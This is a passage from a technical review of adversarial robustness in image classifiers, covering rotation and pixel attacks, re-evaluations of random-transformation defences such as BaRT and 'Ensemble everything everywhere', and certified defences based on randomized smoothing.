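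Still, fixed copies help a spatial attacker less than they would help a pixel attacker. Changing the angle or shift moves all ten copies together, so a spatial attacker cannot adjust them one at a time, whereas a pixel attacker has thousands of values to adjust to fool the classifier at all ten known alignments. Using more copies makes the fixed and random versions more alike, because the share of bad transformations among the copies in each version approaches the true share in the sampling range.

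Fixed copies do make evaluation simpler. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force grid search over a small slice of the space of pixel changes, with one to six dimensions, and compare the result with a gradient attack. On a defence already known to obscure gradients, of the vulnerable images that all the searches together found, a single gradient run found 63% and the grid found 95%. Their slice contains only a tiny part of the pixel changes available to an attacker. Rotations and shifts have only three dimensions, so brute force would cover the attacker's whole range, except for values between grid points. In three dimensions they used 21 values per axis, or up to 9,261 points, compared with 775 in the 2019 grid.

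### Rotating the image and changing its pixels

The attacks described so far change pixel values only by rotating and shifting the image. Engstrom and colleagues also combined a gradient-based pixel attack with rotations and shifts, first chosen at random and then by a grid search for the transformation that made the pixel attack most harmful. The combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone. They ran the combined attack on single networks. For the vote, they reported results only under rotations and shifts.

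Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, likewise found joint attacks stronger than either kind alone, but their spatial attack moves each pixel separately by a small distance, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10 at the setting they recommend. Gradient steps worked well for them, unlike for Engstrom and colleagues. Their spatial attack has two parameters per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image, so this result fits the conjecture that gradient steps fail on rotations and shifts because those have so few parameters. However, the displacements were also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

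Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested whether one network can learn to resist both pixel and spatial attacks. They built one attack of each kind for every training image. One version of the training used only the attack that caused the higher loss ("worse attack" in the table), and the other used both. The spatial attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels, the 2019 range. The CIFAR-10 pixel attacker could change each value by up to 4 levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever of the two attacks works on each image, but does not combine them.

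| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Spatial attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Spatial attacks only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both attacks | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| Worse attack | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training against both threats worked fairly well. The network trained on the worse attack scored 1.4 points lower against pixel attacks and 7.3 points lower against spatial attacks than the networks specialised for each. On MNIST, the same method reached 83.8% against either attack, while the specialised networks reached 91.4% and 94.6% against their own. Training time grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

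Tramèr and Boneh did not test a vote, but their network trained only on spatial attacks kept 82.5% accuracy under a search of the whole spatial range, with one forward pass per image. The best combination of training and voting in 2019 reached 81.5%. This suggests that a larger network, with suitable training, can be an alternative to running a small one ten times. It doesn't show that voting is useless, because Tramèr and Boneh's network was wider and their test set smaller, and adding a vote might have raised their network's accuracy further.

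An attacker who combined spatial changes with pixel changes lowered accuracy more than one who had to choose between them. Tramèr and Boneh made the combined attacker divide a fixed limit between the two. An equal split allowed rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 1.5 pixels and changes to pixel values of up to half the usual bound. Accuracy for the network trained on the worse of the two attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A stronger attack could probably lower it further, because this one chose rotations and shifts at random instead of searching the range. Engstrom and colleagues' combined attacker had an easier task than Tramèr and Boneh's because it could use the full range of both kinds of change.

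Mixing rotations with pixel changes would also defeat a shortcut that Tramèr and Boneh mention. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a defender could send images with black corners to the spatially trained network and all others to the pixel-trained one. If an attacker rotated an image slightly and then changed its pixels, the defender would send it to the spatially trained network, which scored 0.0% against pixel attacks.

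### Whether the two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on one artificial task no classifier can resist both threats. Each input has one strong feature, which nearly reveals the label, and many weak features that each carry a faint trace of it. A small pixel change can reverse all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. A rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is lost among the weak ones. With shifts of up to 3 pixels, $N$ is 49. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is open to the spatial attacker, and one that relies on the weak features is open to the pixel attacker. If $R_{\text{pixel}}$ and $R_{\text{spatial}}$ are its error rates under the two attacks, then

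$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{pixel}}+R_{\text{spatial}}\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

so for large $N$ the average is hardly better than guessing. The bound covers every fixed rule for assigning labels, including a vote over fixed copies. Real images are much richer than this task, and the 65.7% on CIFAR-10 shows that the conflict there is far from total.

Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, reported a stronger conflict. They proved a trade-off on a similar artificial task, and in their experiments networks trained on larger random rotations became easier to fool with pixel changes. They measured spatial accuracy as an average over random transformations, which is a much milder test than the worst case in a grid. When they trained networks on random shifts first and against pixel attacks afterwards, the second stage undid the first stage's gains.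 Tramèr and Boneh trained on both threats together and kept most of the gains, so the order of training may explain part of the difference.

Kamath and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist pixel attacks, one on upright images and the other on images rotated by any angle. The table's column headings appear to be out of order, but the accompanying text makes clear which figures are for pixel attacks. Under those attacks, the first network was about 45% accurate and the second about 33%. The second also seems to have had lower clean accuracy, at 54.3% compared with 79.6%. That difference could account for the whole drop, because 61% of the images the second network got right before the attack stayed correct, compared with 57% for the first. However, the trade-off remains in the researchers' other plots, which count only the predictions that an attack changes.

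The 2019 results favour widening the training range to suit the vote, but the extra rotations may leave the base classifier more exposed to pixel changes. Going from 30 degrees to 40 is, however, a much smaller step than training on the full circle. Kamath and colleagues measured only single networks in their experiments on combined training, as did Tramèr and Boneh, so neither group reports the accuracy of a vote under a combined attack. There is reason to expect such an attack to be effective, because a purely spatial attacker has to find a wide region of rotations and shifts that the classifier gets wrong, whereas one who can also change pixels could use EOT to widen a narrow region until it fills most of the sampling range.

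## Stronger tests of random-transformation defences against pixel attacks, 2019 to 2024

The defences that failed in 2018 used one or two kinds of random transformation, so later designers tried much larger sets. These did well in early tests, but stronger attacks removed most of the gains. All of these tests used pixel attacks, so any rotation or shift came from the defender.

### Many kinds of transformation in random order

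*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak defences into one, called BaRT. It uses up to 25 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, JPEG compression, colour changes, cropping and swirling. For each copy of the image, the defender picks several kinds and their strengths at random, then applies them in random order. The base classifier labels every copy, and the defender takes a majority vote.

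An attacker who wants one pixel change to work on every copy now has to handle far more cases. Random resizing and padding had 12,528 possible patterns, while ten kinds of transformation can be chosen from 25 and ordered in about 12 trillion ways, before counting their strengths.

Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work, and some protection even when the attacker could change pixels by up to 32 levels. According to a post by the chip maker NVIDIA, the higher accuracy was 57.1%, so the earlier defence must have kept about 2.4%. Both are top-5 figures, which count a prediction as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest guesses. According to the same post, attackers who aimed for a particular wrong label never succeeded once the defender applied ten transformations. The tests included EOT with up to 40 draws.

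### Exact gradients instead of imitations

Some of BaRT's transformations give an attacker no useful gradient. When BaRT reduces the number of colours in an image, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, and a slightly larger one makes the output jump. Attackers often get round this by training a small network to imitate the transformation and computing gradients through that network, which is how Raff and colleagues tested BaRT.

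Sitawarin and colleagues suspected the imitations were poor. Raff's team helped with details but could not release its code or trained networks, so Sitawarin's team rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Their attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255 and took 40 steps. The table gives the defence's accuracy for a nearly complete set of 26 transformations, and for the 21 whose gradients an attacker can compute exactly.

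| Gradients the attacker used | 26 transformations | 21 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| None for the transformations, as if they left the image unchanged | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Using the transformations' exact gradients, rather than gradients from networks that imitate them, halved the accuracy of the full defence. Ignoring the transformations altogether also worked better than imitating them, so the imitation networks were weakening the attack.

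One reason is that each output pixel of the imitation networks depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image moves content much further. Errors also accumulate, because the attacker computes gradients through ten transformations in a row and the imitation networks were trained only on untransformed images.

The same networks would imitate rotations badly, because turning an image by 30 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 52 pixels. But bilinear interpolation gives exact gradients for rotations and shifts, so an attacker does not need to imitate them. The difficulty of imitating rotations does not protect a defence made only of rotations and shifts.

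These figures come from a rebuilt defence on fewer classes, so they do not directly correct the 57.1%, but they show that the original attack method could overstate accuracy by a factor of two. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that defenders use only transformations with exact gradients, so that others can test the result.

### A tuned defence and a noisy search

BaRT's weakness could have come from poor settings, which Raff and colleagues had not justified. To find better ones, Sitawarin and colleagues ran an automated search over 33 kinds of transformation and their strengths. They trained and attacked a network in each trial, and one search took about two days on two graphics processors. The search produced the defence with 18 kinds of transformation, 20 copies and averaged probabilities.

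They then attacked it with AutoAttack combined with EOT, with EOT in its usual form, and with their own attack. AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks, built mainly for networks without randomness. Each test used 1,000 images, and the attacker could change pixels by up to 16 levels on Imagenette and 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
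| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Usual EOT attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The usual attack missed almost everything on Imagenette but only four points on CIFAR-10, so readers cannot correct older results by a fixed amount.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance of the gradients, meaning how much they change from one random draw to the next. EOT averages the gradients from a few draws, and when the transformations are highly varied, that average can still be mostly noise. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the loss by 0.1 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across single draws. If the effects follow a bell curve, the average of ten draws has the wrong sign about 38% of the time. With a thousand draws, this falls to about 0.1%.

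A standard result on noisy gradient searches describes the cost. If $\sigma$ measures the spread of the gradient estimates, the remaining error after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Halving the error takes twice as many steps without noise, and four times as many when noise dominates. This result is only a guide, because it assumes a smooth loss with a single peak, which neural networks do not have. But in the experiments, attacks with less variable gradients were consistently stronger.

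The random order of the transformations was one source of noise. When Sitawarin and colleagues used a single order for all the draws within each step, the usual attack reduced accuracy to 51.4% instead of 70.8%. They also changed how the attack measured the network's error, and they carried information over from earlier steps to average out noise over time. Carrying information over seems to have mattered most. Accuracy fell to 23% when the attack carried information over without the new error measure, and to 51% when it used the new error measure without carrying information over.

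The defence's accuracy fell to 6.3% under a better attack, but an evaluator using the ordinary attack would have had little warning of this. Raising the ordinary attack's number of steps from 200 to 800 lowered accuracy only from 73.4% to 71.7%, and doubling the draws per step from 10 to 20 did not lower it at all. Both results could be mistaken for signs that the attack had found the worst case.

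AutoAttack did worst for a different reason. It stops working on an image as soon as the network gives one wrong label, which a random defence may produce by chance. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted any wrong label during the run as a success for AutoAttack, the network never mislabelled 77.3% of Imagenette images.

Too few draws can also make an attack look too strong. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that an evaluator should judge a random defence by its average output, and estimate that average accurately before counting an attack as successful. Evaluators had typically used the same 10 to 30 draws for scoring as for the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues dealt with this by fixing each attacked image and then classifying it ten times with new draws.

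### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, is the usual way to resist pixel attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues combined it with their tuned defence. The table compares this combination with two adversarially trained networks that used no random transformations, one trained with the standard method and one with TRADES.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
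|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

Training added 11 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2 on Imagenette. On both datasets, the combined defence classified 20 copies of every image but still did worse than a single pass through an adversarially trained network.

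The likely obstacle is the amount of computation a strong attack needs. Ten steps are usually enough to attack an ordinary network during training. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 steps for each training update, but their attack needs a thousand or more, so the network learned to resist a weak version of it. They did not have enough computing power to train with a thousand steps, which might still work.

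Worst-of-10 training against rotations and shifts avoids this obstacle, because it has only three parameters to search.

### Random rotations under pixel attack

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested their groups of transformations one at a time on Imagenette. The geometric group is the closest to a vote over rotated copies, since it includes affine transformations, such as rotations and shifts, along with crops, mirror images and swirls. With this group, the defence correctly classified 88.4% of clean images and 0.8% of attacked ones. Noise did best on attacked images, at 8.4%, followed by lossy compression at 3.6%. Blur, colour changes, edge detection and stylisation all scored zero. The attack took only 200 steps, and the researchers expected more steps to bring the remaining figures to zero.

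Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested random rotation by itself. The defence rotated each ImageNet image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way before a pretrained ResNet-50 classified it. The paper's appendix gives the same settings for this test as for the main experiments, which took a majority vote over 500 copies. With changes of up to 8 levels per pixel and only 50 gradient computations, the pixel attack succeeded on every image that the network had labelled correctly. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded on 99%.

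The attack did not need EOT. Fifty steps with one random rotation each did as well as ten steps with five rotations each. An ordinary attack uses a new random rotation at each step, so it averages over rotations across many steps. Gao and colleagues broke the random cropping and resizing defences of 2017 in the same way, with success rates of at least 99%.

Averaging several draws per step helped the attack only when the defence was random enough. Against randomized smoothing with strong noise, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. This fits Sitawarin and colleagues' account of gradient variance. A defence that varies only an angle and two shifts is probably among the easier ones to break with a pixel attack, because its copies differ much less than BaRT's do.

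### Training away the disturbance

Even if random transformations rarely remove a network's vulnerable points, they can appear to protect it. Gao and colleagues argue that this is because a network not trained on transformed images makes errors on them, which hinders the attacker as well as the defender. To recover accuracy on clean images, the defender trains the network on transformed images until the transformations hardly affect its output. The transformations then no longer hinder the attacker either.

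They call a classifier $F$ invariant to a set of transformations $S$ if

$$F(t(x)) = F(x)\quad\text{for every } t\in S \text{ and every image } x.$$

Such a classifier gives every rotated or shifted copy of an attacked image the same label as the attacked image itself, so a pixel change that fools the base classifier also fools the vote.

The effect can be calculated in a simple example where the input is a single number, $x$. Each input belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and is normally distributed around its class value with standard deviation 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$, and the attacker can move $x$ by up to 1. The defence adds a random amount to $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. After training, the classifier subtracts 1 to correct for the average shift. The last column of the table is the product of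 the other two.

| Classifier | Right before the attack | Share of those still right afterwards | Right afterwards, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| The same, after training | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which leaves out inputs the model misclassified before the attack. By that measure the defence helps at first, then training reduces the benefit and the vote removes it. But accuracy under attack stays at 50% of all inputs throughout, so the defence gives no protection. It misclassifies some of the vulnerable inputs before the attack, so they no longer count as successes for the attacker. If the attacker can move $x$ by only 0.5, the same formulas give lower accuracy under attack with the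 defence, at 61% of all inputs before training and 64% after, compared with 69% without it.

Experiments with real networks gave similar results. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images. Training the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Most of the protection was lost before clean accuracy fully recovered, so stopping the training early would not have preserved both protection and accuracy.

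Their results for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. The attacker aimed for one particular wrong label. The noise level is the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Noise level | Clean, before training | Attack succeeds, before | Clean, after training | Attack succeeds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
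| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

Training made the attack more successful at every noise level. But a network that scores 10% to 15% on ten classes is doing little better than guessing, so the near-zero success rates before training are weak evidence of useful protection. After training, stronger noise still reduced the attacker's success considerably, but it also lowered clean accuracy. The argument therefore does not show that every random transformation is worthless once a network has learned to handle it.

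Gao and colleagues expect the same weakness in the diffusion-model defence DiffPure. They note that its original evaluation used only 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws each, which may be too few. They could not confirm this with a stronger test because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

Random transformations can still hinder an attacker who knows little about them. Sharad and colleagues found that added randomness helped against attackers who knew the network but not the defence, with little loss of clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues also see some use for randomness against attackers limited to a few queries, although a patient attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the model's outputs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include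 it. Lucas and colleagues suggest checking this directly by evaluating a version of the defence with fixed draws alongside the random one.

### Invariance against a spatial attacker

Invariance helps a pixel attacker by removing a source of confusion, but it protects against a spatial attacker. If the classifier $F$ is invariant to every transformation in $S$ and the attacker picks a rotation or shift $a$ from $S$, then $F(a(x)) = F(x)$, so the attack does not change the prediction.

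The one-number example does not show this difference. In that example, the attacker and the defender both change $x$, much as they both rotate the image in a spatial attack. But $x$ also determines the class, so no accurate classifier could ignore changes to it. A network can learn to ignore the angle of a photographed horse because the angle does not determine the class.

The 2019 results also suggest that the argument about pixel attacks does not apply unchanged to spatial attacks. Worst-of-10 training greatly raised accuracy under the spatial grid attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with or without the vote. If the pixel argument applied unchanged, training should have made the defended classifier easier to attack.

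One part of the argument does carry over: if a network were completely invariant, all copies would get the same label and the vote would add nothing. The vote would waste computation but would not be a weakness. After worst-of-10 training, the vote's gain shrank on ImageNet, which may be an early sign of this effect, but it grew on CIFAR-10, so some training can also make the vote more useful.

A useful classifier cannot be completely invariant to rotation. If it gave every possible image the same label before and after any turn of up to 15 degrees, then, ignoring interpolation error and cropping, it would also have to keep that label after two such turns, then three, until it labelled a 6 and an upside-down 6 alike. A classifier that distinguishes them must change its label somewhere between the two, and errors near that point can still make the vote wrong.

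Training on rotations protects against spatial attacks, but the rotated copies then give little protection against pixel attacks. In Gao and colleagues' test, the pixel attack succeeded every time even though the network had no special training on rotations, so such training could have removed hardly any protection. Neither they nor Sitawarin and colleagues let the attacker choose a rotation or shift.

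### Several noisy resolutions in one pass

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges each version to full size and adds noise again. It then stacks the versions into one input, so the network processes them in a single pass instead of classifying them one by one. The released code also makes random changes such as jitter and shifts in contrast and colour.

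The defence combines predictions from several layers inside the network. A small classifier attached to each of these layers gives every class a score. A rule called CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. The defence then uses the third-highest layer score for each class. A single layer with an extreme score therefore cannot decide the label, as it can when logits are averaged.

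Its designers reported that, without adversarial training, it reached 72% accuracy under pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. As further evidence, they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the score for "cat", and the result had cat-like features. Networks that truly resist pixel attacks often behave this way.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the official code and attacked it with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. To check the original evaluation, they plotted the network's loss around an image and found many sharp spikes. Fixing the random draws removed much of this roughness, so randomness was the main obstacle to a gradient search on the full defence.

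They also ran a test with a known answer, replacing the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had a differently labelled image within the attacker's reach. A sufficiently strong attack should then succeed on every image, but the original attack succeeded on only 60%.

The table follows their attack as they strengthened it. Each row from the fourth to the sixth adds to the one above.

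| Pixel attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack built on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two separately developed attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

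Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The resulting images also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradients. The combination of methods was new, but the attack used only known techniques. The cat-like images were weak evidence of robustness, because a network can produce them and still fail under small pixel changes.

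Zhang and colleagues attacked only 100 images from each data set. A result of 11% could therefore be off by about three points in either direction by chance, and by more in an unlucky sample, but this error is small compared with the fall of 51 points. Their results do not cover the designers' strongest, unreleased versions, which used larger networks, longer runs and adversarial training.

The first version of the report, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had an error in its attack, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes could grow to ten times the permitted size. The revised report corrects this and adds results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The figures of 11% and 14% come from this revision. Zhang and colleagues also saved the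 final attacked images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence.

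## Proving that the vote cannot change, 2020 to 2026

A grid attack tests only the rotations on its grid, whereas a proof would cover every rotation up to a given size. Researchers obtained such proofs for votes by adapting randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over copies of an image with random pixel noise. A proof against pixel attacks already existed for that method.

### The guarantee for pixel noise

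Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard form of that proof in 2019. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it receives the runner-up. A pixel attacker cannot change the winning label as long as the attack is smaller than

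$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The size of the attack here is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point that has a share $p$ of the area under the standard normal curve to its left, so it is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. The certified radius $r$ grows when the copies agree more and when the noise is stronger, though stronger noise usually makes the copies agree less.

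The formula needs only the two probabilities, which the defender can estimate by classifying many copies and counting the labels. It requires no knowledge of the network's layers, so it works for large ImageNet networks. But it gives little direct protection against rotations, because turning a picture usually changes its pixel values by much more than $r$.

### Random angles in place of random pixels

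*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) moved the randomness from the pixel values to the transformation. For rotations, the defender turns each copy by a random angle from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then takes a majority vote. The method differs from the 2019 vote only in how it draws the angles.

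Their theorem assumes that transformations add up exactly. If $\psi_\gamma$ is a rotation by $\gamma$ degrees, then rotating by $\gamma$ and afterwards by $\beta$ must give the same image as one rotation by the sum:

$$\psi_\beta(\psi_\gamma(x))=\psi_{\beta+\gamma}(x).$$

Under this assumption, the vote returns the same label for the original image and for every version rotated by up to $r$ degrees. The formula for $r$ is the one above, with $\sigma$ now in degrees.

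The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. An attack by $\gamma$ degrees moves the centre of the defender's random angles from 0 to $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is positive, angles far below zero become much less likely and angles far above zero much more likely. The winning label therefore loses the most if all the angles that produce it lie at the low end, below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Even then, its probability after the attack is

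$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\gamma/\sigma)$. This upper bound equals the lower bound on the winner's probability when $\gamma = r$. For any smaller attack, the winner stays ahead wherever the network's errors lie.

### How many copies a proof needs

The defender never knows $p_A$ exactly, so they use a lower limit that holds at a stated confidence. If only half of all possible copies received a given label, ten random copies would all receive it once in 1,024 tries, or about 0.1% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on $p_A$ after ten unanimous votes is therefore only slightly above one half.

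With $n$ unanimous votes, the lower limit on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$, and $p_B$ can be at most $1-p_A$. The table gives the resulting certified radius for $\sigma = 15$ degrees, assuming that rotations add up exactly. The last column is for angles drawn uniformly between −15 and 15 degrees, as in the 2019 vote but without its shifts. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) gives the radius for uniform draws between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ as $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$.

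| Unanimous copies | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Radius, normal draws | Radius, even draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.04° | 0.04° |
| 100 | 93.3% | 22.5° | 13.0° |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 36.9° | 14.8° |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 57.2° | 15.0° |

A small vote can be useful in practice even though it proves almost nothing about any one image. Voting over ten copies certifies a rotation of only 0.04 degrees, which is too small to be useful to an attacker, and only when all ten votes agree. Yet the ten-copy vote helped raise measured accuracy under the CIFAR-10 grid attack to 82%.

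Certifying a radius of 30 degrees with normally distributed draws takes about 300 copies, all classified the same way. With uniform draws from the 2019 range, no number of copies is enough, because the radius can never exceed 15 degrees. A defender who wants proofs should therefore draw from a wider range and train the base classifier to handle it. Fischer and colleagues' main tests used a standard deviation of 30 degrees.

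### Why real rotations break the theorem

Rotating a real image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation introduces interpolation error and cuts off the corners. The theorem applies to copies that the defender could make by rotating the original once, but the copies of an attacked image have been rotated twice, first by the attacker and then by the defender.

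Fischer and colleagues computed the radius as if two successive rotations were the same as one rotation by the combined angle, then tried random rotations within that radius on 30 images from each of several data sets. They found a rotation that changed the vote's label for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and no MNIST images. In a second test, they removed the corners as a source of error by retraining the networks on images with everything outside a central circle blackened. The CIFAR-10 count fell to 10. The label changes disappeared when they then replaced the two successive rotations with a single one by the combined angle, which only an experimenter who knows the attack can do. Interpolation and lost corners had therefore caused the changes, rather than chance in the sampling.

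Interpolation also creates a problem that does not arise with pixel attacks. Suppose a defender receives an image $x'$ and proves that the vote's label stays the same under any pixel change smaller than $r$. If the attacker made $x'$ from an original $x$ by a change that small, then $x$ is also within $r$ of $x'$, so the proof covers it. The defender then knows that the attack has not altered the label, without seeing the original.

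This reasoning fails for rotations. If the attacker rotated the original $x$ by 20 degrees to get $x'$, rotating $x'$ back produces a blurred copy of $x$ with missing corners. A proof that covers every rotation of $x'$ therefore guarantees nothing about $x$ unless the defender also bounds the difference between $x$ and this copy.

### Three ways of handling the error

Fischer and colleagues offered three versions of the defence, which differ in how they treat this difference.

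The heuristic version does not account for it and gives no guarantee. It classifies 1,000 rotated or shifted copies of an image, using ordinary networks with no special training. The table gives accuracy before and after a worst-of-100 attack.

| Transformation | Data set | Single network, clean | Single network, attacked | Vote, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% |
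| Rotation up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| Rotation up to 30° | ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| Shift up to 4 pixels | MNIST | 99% | 3% | 53% |
| Shift up to 4 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| Shift up to 20 pixels | ImageNet | 76% | 65% | 75% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the 5 points that the 2019 vote added to a standard network, but the attack was weaker. It searched for transformations that fool the base classifier, not the vote, and it never combined rotations with shifts. An adaptive attacker would probably do better. The vote took about one second per image on the small data sets and five to seven seconds on ImageNet.

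The other two versions bound the interpolation error. With $\gamma$ for the attacker's angle and $\beta$ for the defender's, it is

$$\epsilon(\beta,\gamma,x)=\psi_\beta(\psi_\gamma(x))-\psi_{\beta+\gamma}(x).$$

Suppose its $\ell_2$ norm never exceeds a number $E$. The theorem then applies again if the classifier inside the vote gives the same label to any two images that differ by at most $E$. Randomized smoothing with pixel noise can guarantee this, so the defender runs one vote inside another. The outer vote is over rotated copies, and each copy gets its label from an inner vote over thousands of noisy versions of it.

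A bound that holds for all angles is hard to compute, so Fischer and colleagues accept one that fails for a small share $\rho$ of the defender's random angles. They compensate by subtracting $\rho$ from $p_A$ and adding it to $p_B$:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\rho)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B+\rho)\Big).$$

The distributional version sets $E$ using training images and estimates the share of new images for which it holds. If that share is 99%, the certificate applies to a random image from the same source with about 99% probability. A larger $E$ covers more images but requires the inner vote to withstand larger differences. Computing $E$ separately for each test image gives tighter bounds but requires the original image, so the defender can use this variant to measure how often the classifier withstands rotations, but not to check whether a newly received image is safe.

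The individual version gives a guarantee for the received image itself. The defender works backwards from that image to a range of possible values for each pixel of the original. Each received pixel is a weighted average of a few original ones, so its value limits what those could have been. Combining the limits from neighbouring pixels, and repeating this ten times, narrows the ranges. The defender also splits the attack range into small intervals of angle, and rules out any interval that leaves a pixel with no possible value. The largest interpolation error over all the originals that remain gives $E$.

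This worked on MNIST for small attacks. With rotations of up to 10 degrees, the vote was right on 82% of attacked images, and the defender could prove that the label matched the original's for 81%. With shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%. On ImageNet the ranges stayed too wide, and the estimated error was around 40, but the inner vote could handle no more than about 2.

### Certified accuracy and running time

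The table gives Fischer and colleagues' results for the distributional version, with an $E$ that covers 99% of images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into ten broad classes.

| Data set | Base classifier, clean | Rotated copies | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° | Seconds per image |
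|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 200 | 88% | 85% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 50 | 28% | 19% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 200 | 30% | 25% | 351 |
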